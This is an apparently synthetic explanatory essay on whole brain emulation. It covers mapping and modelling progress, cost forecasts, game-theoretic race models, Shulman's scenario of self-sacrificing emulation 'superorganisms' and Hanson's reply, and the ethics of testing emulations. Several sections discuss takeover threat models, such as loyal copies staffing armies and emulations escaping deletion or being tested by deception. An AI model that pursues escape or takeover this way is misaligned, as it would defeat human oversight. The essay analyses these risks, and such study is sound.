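# Whole brain emulation: the danger of a race and the cost of delay

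## What whole brain emulation is and how far it has come

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the structure of a particular brain into software, closely enough that the software behaves as the brain's owner would. The word "emulation" also means the resulting mind. No one has yet emulated even a mouse, but people already disagree about how fast the work should go. If emulation would let people carry on after their bodies fail, then with every year of delay, people may die who could have been saved. But developers may also race to build emulations and neglect safety if the resulting minds would be powerful and easy to copy, in which case slowing down could do a lot of good. In *Whole brain emulation*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours encourages research on how to govern the technology but is unsure whether speeding it up would be good overall.

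Modern work on whole brain emulation goes back to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford University. Their *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) treated the idea, then still largely theoretical, as an engineering project and examined what it would take. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, covered the same subject seventeen years later. It is probably the best single guide to the technical state of the field, though it leaves out ethics and the question of whether a personality would survive the copying.

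They keep the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by whatever means, and an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal process at some chosen level of physical detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would contain the memory trace itself, or could report that there was none. The definition leaves open how much detail is enough, and nobody knows whether an emulation would need to reproduce whole neurons, parts of neurons or individual molecules. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who works on brain mapping, says there is no scientific consensus on what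 "good enough" means.

### From a brain to a running program

To emulate a brain, researchers preserve and scan it, turn the images into a wiring diagram and a set of neuron models, and run the result on a computer.

To scan a brain, technicians chemically fix the dead tissue so that its structure holds, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes how a team cut the nervous system of one male fruit fly into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair, and scanned again. The scanning took a year on seven electron microscopes.

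The scanning methods now in view destroy the brain because they have to resolve very small structures. Neurons communicate at synapses, junctions whose parts measure tens of nanometres. An electron microscope can resolve these only on an exposed surface or in a very thin slice, so researchers have to cut the brain away to see inside it. Methods that leave a person unharmed, such as functional MRI and scalp electrodes, cannot pick out single neurons. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer like the one in nappies to swell tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the same detail, but it too works on chemically preserved tissue. A brain preserved at death might be scanned later.

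Software next aligns the images and traces every neuron through them to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into fragments or fuses two into one, and people have to scroll through the images to correct these mistakes. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts the proofreading time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is far larger and has many more branches. For most of the field's history, this labour has been the main obstacle to mapping anything bigger than an insect.

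A connectome is a static map, so to simulate a brain, modellers attach equations to each neuron in it. A common choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which keeps a running total of its inputs, adding those from excitatory synapses and subtracting those from inhibitory ones, each weighted by the strength of the connection. The total leaks away over time, but if it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a signal to its partners and resets. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track the ion channels in its membrane. Schons estimates that even a simple model has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers per neuron, all of which the modellers have to set. Finally, they connect the network to a simulated or robotic body so that it can receive sensory input and produce movement.

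### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Most of the difficulty lies in setting those numbers. Electron microscope images show which neurons touch and roughly how large each synapse is, but very little about which receptors and ion channels are present. These determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. Researchers can fill the gap by recording neural activity in a living animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no organism in which anyone has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system in a roundworm. They last minutes or hours and are usually too slow to catch individual spikes.

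There is also direct evidence that the wiring between neurons does not fully determine how they signal to each other. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a worm's head and watched how the rest responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the anatomy would not have predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

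A connectome records the brain's connections at one moment, but learning changes them. It strengthens some and weakens others within minutes, and grows or prunes them over days and years. The rules for those changes depend on chemistry that the images mostly miss. A model built from the map alone has fixed connections, so it can react to a stimulus but cannot form a memory of having done so, which would be disabling for an emulation of a person.

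It may be possible to close the gap, at least in small circuits. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a connectome of part of the hindbrain with other information about the circuit. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one signal-processing circuit, and building it took much more than the connectome.

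### What a mind in software could do

If all of this worked for a human being, the resulting mind would be a program that its operator could copy, turning one experienced engineer into a hundred. The operator could also store a saved state, a snapshot from which to restart the emulation after a mishap or make further copies. An emulation would not age. Its speed-up, the number of subjective hours it lives through in one hour of clock time, could be above or below one depending on the hardware. 80,000 Hours expects digital people to bring rapid economic growth, and worries that minds which never die could lock in a society's values for a very long time. How much of this would happen depends heavily on the cost of computing.

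### Worms and flies

Sceptics usually raise the case of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after some fifteen years of work. They had pieced it together from slices of five different animals. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, but there is still no convincing digital worm. Two models reproduce some of the worm's movement but not its ability to learn. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated body that can crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, links a model of the nervous system to a body and an environment and reproduces the animal's zigzag movement.

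Davy Deng, another doctoral student at MIT, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Schons emphasizes the missing recordings. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its diameter every second and twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, so in this respect the smallest nervous system is harder to study than some larger ones. The two explanations are compatible. Forty years without a digital worm is good evidence that a connectome is not sufficient, but much weaker evidence that emulation cannot work, since no one has yet had the data that a fair attempt would need.

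Work on fruit flies has gone better. A consortium completed a map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024, and two larger maps followed in 2026. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a female's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, with about 160,000 neurons in all. Proofreading the map took 155 people about three and a half years, for a total of 38.6 person-years of work. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, maps the brain and nerve cord of a male. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain, whose team at Google helped to make it.

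Bates and colleagues had identified the cells on both sides of only 18 per cent of the detected synapses in the female brain-and-cord map, so "complete" needs qualifying. The map's connection counts between cell types still agree closely with those in earlier maps.

Researchers have already built working models from these maps. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley gave each neuron in the female brain map a leaky integrate-and-fire equation and fed a simulated taste of sugar into the taste neurons. Activity spread through the network to the neurons that drive feeding, in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also handled antennal grooming. Schons, who admires the work, points out that most of the virtual brain was kept silent during these tests to avoid interference, and that the model did not fly, socialise or learn.

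Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, now heads engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In March 2026 Eon released a video of this brain model steering a virtual fly body towards food, stopping to groom, and eating. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the claim of a complete emulation connected to a body.

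Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The system combines published models of the fly's brain, visual pathway and body. Every 15 milliseconds it converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and passes simple instructions such as "turn" or "go forward" to the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Eon calls the visual input "decorative" because it barely changes what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon adds that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

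Other neuroscientists thought that even this left too much room for misreading. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd counterpart in which a worm's connectome controlled a virtual fly's body. They sent signals from 148 sensors on the fly at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's legs, while the worm's own connections stayed fixed. The creature walked very realistically, though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's connectome, since all the learning took place in the artificial network between brain and body.

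The result counts against treating lifelike movement as a sign of a faithful brain model. The setup differs somewhat from Eon's, in which a few command neurons direct a controller that can already produce walking, but in both cases the walking is evidence about the controllers. The connectome could be contributing the choice of when to turn, groom or feed, and the better evidence for that is the older comparison with recordings from living flies, which involved no simulated body. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that, without fuller details from Eon, it was unclear whether the company's model is any more accurate than a random network. Shiu largely conceded the point about the label, telling the magazine, "I think it's fair to say that this is not a full blown copy," and suggesting "digital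 twin" or "embodied model" instead.

The larval zebrafish may be the more informative animal. It is transparent, so researchers can film its neurons at work and then scan the same brain. A collaboration between Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish during behavioural tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. By September 2026 the team had released a preliminary version of the combined data, but not the fully proofread map. Such a dataset could show how much of a brain's activity researchers can predict from its structure. Emulating larger brains will depend on the answer, because no one expects to record all of their neurons.

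### Mice and people

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped densely is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the map. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

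The estimated cost of a full map of a mouse brain has fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading a further $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough, though the same essay also gives a figure of "low hundreds of millions" for the first map. Most of the drop comes from proofreading. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts the human share of that work by a factor of about 80, and the non-profit E11 Bio is developing protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, making it easier to trace. The McGovern Institute still cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years for the mouse. Schons's figure seems best read as what a well-funded project could do if the new methods work at scale, which they have not yet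 done.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than a thousand times as many as the mouse brain. Researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex at synaptic resolution, which is less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote about this work, researchers had fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample. Images of the whole brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

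Mapping the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to one cent per neuron to bring the total down to about a billion dollars.

The same caution applies to announcements of human-scale models. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer, at a small fraction of real speed. The group had no connectome, so it estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and it gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about its usefulness and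 feasibility. Even if such a model predicted brain activity well, it would still be a simulation in the roadmap's sense unless it also reproduced the causes of that activity. The field has had large disappointments before. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion. Several of the original aims "proved harder to reach than expected", according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

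Forecasts for emulating the human brain are uncertain. Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, within three to eight years, given an investment of around $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these numbers optimistic. Either project could cost ten times as much, and the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would be close to 2100 at the latest. Even the estimate of tens of billions assumes that prices will keep falling, because Schons's extrapolation from current equipment costs gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, also expects human emulation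 to take a few decades and calls it a matter of "when, not if", but one of its scientists helped to write the 2025 report, so its estimate is hardly independent.

Money and AI could both shift the dates a great deal. The field is small enough for more money to matter, since Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. AI has already made the 2023 estimate for proofreading out of date. Schons doubts that it will speed up everything else as much, because so much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can go. That seems right for staining and slicing, but less clearly so for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure, where much of the difficulty is analytical.

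The forecasts are also for a less advanced technology than the one in dispute. Researchers will almost certainly pool recordings and scans from many brains to get enough data, so Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, working as a human brain does but not reproducing any particular person's. Emulating a specific person, with their memories and character, is a further step, and Schons gives no date for it.

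## The case that a race to emulation would be dangerous

A race is a contest in which each developer gains by finishing first and can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. People who fear a race to emulation usually start from the economics of copying. Each extra copy of a skilled worker would cost a developer only the hardware to run it, so making more copies would be profitable as long as each earned more than its hardware cost to rent.

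Carl Shulman wrote *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Shulman expects emulations to do almost any job more cheaply than people. The economy might then double every few weeks, and wages for most jobs might fall below what a person needs to live on.

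When growth is that fast, a small lead soon becomes a large one. If two economies start equal, and one doubles every four weeks and the other every five, the first will be about six times the size of the second after a year. If they doubled every 20 and 25 years instead, which is closer to how the world economy grows today, the same proportional advantage would make the first less than 1 per cent larger after a year. Real doubling times would depend on hardware and could be much longer, but a government that believed figures like these would badly want to be first.

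### Shulman's superorganisms

Most of Shulman's paper is about what happens once emulations exist. It describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members all accept deletion to further the group's aims. Such groups would have large advantages over emulations that care about their own survival.

One advantage comes from saved states. People work much less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when they are asleep. An emulation's operator could save its state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short job came in. When the copy finished, the operator would delete it and give the hardware to a fresh one. For a longer job, the operator could have a copy read the background material, save it again, and start further copies from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks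 that take less than about an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds, and an emulation that wanted to keep living would try to escape.

That gain would come only once, but improvements in training could accumulate. A developer could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different kinds of education, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulated brains to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. The developer could afford experiments on this scale only if it could delete the failures and reuse their hardware.

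The same methods could produce workers with reliable loyalties. Copies of one saved state start out with the same motives, which the developer could check by testing some copies in staged situations and inspecting their software. Experience might change those motives, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before that happened. Any number of them could then work together without contracts or courts. For instance, they would not copy themselves without limit and so drive down the profits from an improved emulation.

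Shulman thinks enough people would agree to live like this. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who holds the first view might think that being deleted and restarted from last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier does. Shulman acknowledges that the survey is only loosely relevant, because it asked about a later copy of oneself, not one running at the same time. But developers would need only a few willing people, and could use training to make them more willing.

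Competition could make superorganisms dominant without anyone planning it. In an open market, owners would keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered the cost of its hardware. At that point, even a modest advantage would let one group outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run.

A government could forbid all this, but its economy would grow more slowly. If economies doubled in weeks, a country that allowed self-sacrificing emulations could soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and other countries would have to drop their rules or accept its dominance.

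Shulman adds that such a country might be readier to fight. In one example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For inhabitants who care about their own lives, the attack would be a disaster, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90 per cent of its members is no worse than the deletion and replacement that goes on every day, since it can build new hardware with the spoils of war. Fear of losses would therefore do little to deter it. The example assumes that enough hardware and saved states would survive the retaliation for the superorganism to rebuild, and an enemy would presumably target those.

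Shulman reaches a mixed conclusion about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom had earlier described two ways emulations could cause such a catastrophe. Emulations with bad values might take over the world, or unrestrained competition might gradually remove happiness, humour and even consciousness from the population. Superorganisms make a takeover easier, because one group could staff a whole army and police force with loyal copies. For the same reason, they could help to end the competition, and rival states might even use joint teams of copies to enforce treaties. The dangerous period would last until someone ended the competition. Groups that fell behind could not afford to keep running, so groups would be under great pressure to adopt alterations that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or changed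 values.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations since the 1990s and whose growth estimates Shulman uses, replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. Hanson accepts that shared values help people to coordinate, but thinks they are much harder to achieve than Shulman allows. Values are well integrated within a single brain, less so in a family or a firm, and much less so in a nation. Hanson also doubts that a large mind keeps its values in something like a small separate file that an operator could copy everywhere unchanged. Parts of a system that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and these differences could be hard to find and correct.

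Constant deletion would also throw away what the copies learn. A thousand copies doing a thousand different jobs would each pick up different skills, and there may be no easy way to combine those skills in one mind. An operator who restarts everyone from a single saved state has to choose the version that does best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, and that selecting for more loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

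Hanson expects property rights, contracts and trade to bring most of the gains at lower cost. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers long lived on similar terms, since they starved if their land did not feed them. Hanson concedes that copies of one highly trained worker might fill a range of jobs and find it a bit easier to coordinate. Groups with shared values might then be somewhat larger than they are now, but they would still fall far short of spanning a civilisation.

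The point about lost learning seems right for long careers but weaker for jobs that last an hour, where Shulman expects restarting to be most useful. Overall, the reply makes a world takeover by one superorganism look less likely. It does much less to show that competition would be safe, because Hanson's own picture includes emulations that live only as long as they can pay, and these would have strong reasons to accept risky alterations. The reply also affects how desperate a race would be, because coming second is more tolerable if the first developer wins a rich market rather than control of the world.

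### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety teams might give up to be the first to build powerful AI. They say their model also fits other technology races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

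Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader wins at safety level s, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance of a safe outcome multiplied by the value of a rival's success. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − D, and winning at that level would be worth about s − D to it. Overtaking therefore pays if

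s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of at most D/e, because any higher level gives the runner-up a reason to overtake. If D/e is greater than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The runner-up then gains nothing by overtaking. It would have to cut its safety to 0.05, making a win worth 0.05, and letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.25 × (1 − 0.8). If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could have overtaken at just under 0.3, far better than the 0.1 it would get from losing. The leader would have had to cut its precautions in response, and the two would have kept undercutting each other until the leader's safety reached 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with Δ for the lead.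 It describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

To see how the risk varies, they draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ means that skill counts for more in the race and cutting corners for less. They then compare teams that know different amounts. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

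| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Lowering enmity to e = 0.5 reduces the figure for two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 per cent. Extra teams usually increase the danger, because the leader tends to have a smaller lead. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

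Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions. But when enmity is below its maximum and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability run less risk than teams that know only their own.

The small number of likely teams may be the most encouraging part of this for emulation. Schons's optimistic estimate for a first human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, which few organisations could pay. It is less clear how much time a developer would save by cutting corners. In the model, each unit of safety given up adds one unit of speed, but even a reckless developer could stain and slice a brain only as fast as the chemistry allows. The temptation to cut corners would probably be strongest at the end, when a developer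 has a scan and has to decide how long to test the emulation before using it.

### Newer models and an experiment

Several more recent models, also of AI, give little reason to revise the 2013 result on the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry devotes more of its resources to speed.

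Researchers disagree more about whether fear of disaster would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to go first, and they always deploy too early. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that it can. They model two states that can either race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the states regard catastrophe as bad enough, a joint pause is stable, and in the extreme case each would pause whatever the other did. If they are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. The disagreement seems to depend on whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it.

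The 2013 model can give the same result as Roussel and colleagues, although this is hard to see from the way it scales payoffs. They run from 0 for disaster to 1 for victory, so e measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. Suppose a team scores victory at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −4. Losing is then four-fifths of the way up from disaster to victory, so e is only 0.2, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose complete safety. The most dangerous race is therefore one between developers who do not take the danger seriously. This is a worry with emulation because it is easy to assume that a copy of a human mind must be safe.

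Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh replace the single choice in the 2013 model with decisions made over time. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm advances until it decides to stop for good, and each advance of the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances beyond a definite point. If they are slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. They race if the risk is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either if it is in between. Restraint is harder if they can hide their progress until they deploy.

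This result and the seemingly opposite 2013 finding concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider information about how strong a rival is before everyone makes one final choice, while Fudenberg and Koh consider information about what a rival is doing now, which a firm can respond to. Secrecy about capabilities could make a race safer, and secrecy about whether anyone has stopped could make it more dangerous, but in practice it would be hard to have one without the other.

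There is little evidence on how real people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves brought larger rewards but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful if this risk could reach 90 per cent than if it could reach only 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This resembles the downward ratchet in the 2013 model, but it is weak evidence about a race towards a shared disaster,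 because the researchers looked for the pattern after their main predictions failed and the setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk.

### What haste could do to the emulated

Developers in the race models hold back only because a disaster would hurt them too. If an emulation is badly made, it might be the only one to suffer, so its maker would have even less reason to slow down.

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposes to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. His reason is that there is no agreed way to tell whether software can suffer. An emulated mouse might get virtual painkillers, and an emulated person would deserve the same respect as anyone else.

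The first human emulations are probably the most likely to go wrong. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom their makers would have a duty to look after. Switching off such an emulation would be wrong if it would be wrong to let a human being in the same condition die. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's worry that this could leave a large number of emulation "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Developers could keep the number down by spending longer on animals and on better scans, but a race would tempt them to start early and delete the failures.

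Consent is a problem from the beginning. Scanning destroys the brain, so scanning a living volunteer would amount to assisted suicide with unknown odds of success. The emulated person's legal position would be unclear, especially if there were several copies. Live Science reports Sandberg asking whether a contract or a marriage would bind every copy, whether each would be guilty of the original's crimes, and how they would divide property and votes. Gizmodo adds that an operator could edit or instantly erase an emulation, and that pirates could trade in illegal copies. Inverse quotes a more general warning from Sandberg, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." *Sims and Vulnerability* treats protecting emulated minds as mainly a matter of designing institutions, and in a race there might be no time to build them.

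Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma. She starts out as an average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans, much like the generic first emulation that Schons expects. Trial and error takes several million years' worth of brain activity to bring her mind to a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million before she can think coherently. Her makers then test her by tricking her into believing she has escaped, and if they dislike what she does, they erase her memory and adjust her brain. As in Shulman's account, they keep returning her to her most productive states, which for office work means believing she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

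The philosophers Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this story. Emma's makers create her for their own ends, destroy earlier versions of her, make her suffer, deceive her, brainwash her, watch her constantly, exploit her labour, confine her, stunt her abilities and give her no political voice. Her consent would not excuse these wrongs. She cannot consent in advance to the process that makes her able to consent, and her makers cannot get informed consent from someone they have to deceive. Bradley and Saad offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast.

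They argue that doubts about consciousness do not settle the matter either, because on current evidence it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma's interests matter about as much as an ordinary person's below 1 per cent. Her last round of tests takes about ten billion subjective years, so even at 1 per cent the expected mistreatment would be 100 million subjective years.

Many of these wrongs are safety measures. Emma's makers deceive, confine and monitor her to protect humanity from her. A developer that takes more safety precautions (a higher s in the race model) might therefore treat its emulations worse, and a slower schedule would help the emulations only if developers used the time to find kinder methods.

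The makers might also say that if they took the time to treat Emma well, a less scrupulous rival would finish first. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because developers who act on it create the competition they fear. That is a good argument for a joint commitment, but a weaker one for a developer acting alone, because in the race model that developer loses if its safety goes above D/e. Bradley and Saad admit that the point may not be decisive.

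### Who would volunteer

Shulman recommends shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. A hurried project would probably select for the wrong traits. A healthy person who volunteers for an early scan accepts a high chance of dying for nothing, so volunteers would tend to be unusually tolerant of risk. They would also have to accept that their copies will be deleted, and perhaps subjected to experiments that leave many of them psychologically broken. People who found this horrifying would stay away, including some of those who would be most careful about changes to their own values. The market would then favour whoever objected least. These selection effects matter more than they would in hiring staff, because a developer could make a million copies of one reckless person.

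Some factors would weaken this effect. A dying patient has less to lose, so volunteering is weaker evidence of that person's attitude to risk. Developers could also scan the preserved brains of people who have already died, or average many brains as Emma's makers do, although they would still be choosing among people who had signed up. Many people keen on uploading today also worry about the dangers of AI, which might make them more careful. No one has measured any of these effects. The argument about risk tolerance seems the most solid because it depends only on the procedure being dangerous and people choosing it freely.

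### How few call for a slowdown

Very few authors call outright for slowing emulation down. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay emulations, and AI systems with similar moral claims, until the ethical problems are resolved, but they worry more about mistreatment than about the danger of a race. Shulman asks for more research and for care in choosing the first emulations. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

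Their model does not support delay as such. The risk depends on enmity, the number of teams, what they know and how much skill matters, and delay helps only if it changes one of these for the better. It could easily do the opposite, for example if cheaper scanning let more teams enter. According to the publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg wrote in the 2014 paper that early studies suggest emulations could be "a massively disruptive force". But in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), written with Peter Eckersley, Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner.

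## The case that emulation should come sooner

Eckersley and Sandberg give a reason for haste that doesn't depend on whether delay would lead to deaths. They think emulation would change the world more gradually if it arrived while processors were slower. If chips keep improving while scanning and brain modelling lag behind, there will already be enough hardware to run a huge number of copies of the first working emulation, or a few very fast ones. Writers on the subject call this spare computing power a hardware overhang.

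### One breakthrough at two dates

A rough calculation shows how much the date could matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post, estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Running it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The emulation would experience at most about five subjective hours in each of those hours, so a subjective hour would cost at least about $4,000.

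Suppose a developer makes the breakthrough today and can spend $200,000 an hour, or about $1.75 billion a year. It could run ten emulations, and hardly any job would justify paying $4,000 an hour for them. Scientists would study them, legislators would argue about them, and most people's work would stay the same.

If the same breakthrough came when computers were 1,000 times cheaper, the same budget would run 10,000 emulations, and an hour of their work would cost $4, or $16 at the high end of the estimate. Employers would want them for almost any desk job. If prices halve every two years, computers would take about twenty years to become that much cheaper. After an early breakthrough, the number of emulations would grow from ten to 10,000 over those years, whereas after a late one it would reach 10,000 about as fast as the developer could copy the files.

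Sandberg explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), about a talk on AI in general that he gave with Shulman. If hardware holds a technology back, the first project to succeed will already be using about as much computing power as anyone can afford, so it will have little left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If the technology instead needs a new insight, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for it. More staff may not speed the search much, since 10,000 people working for a year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten.

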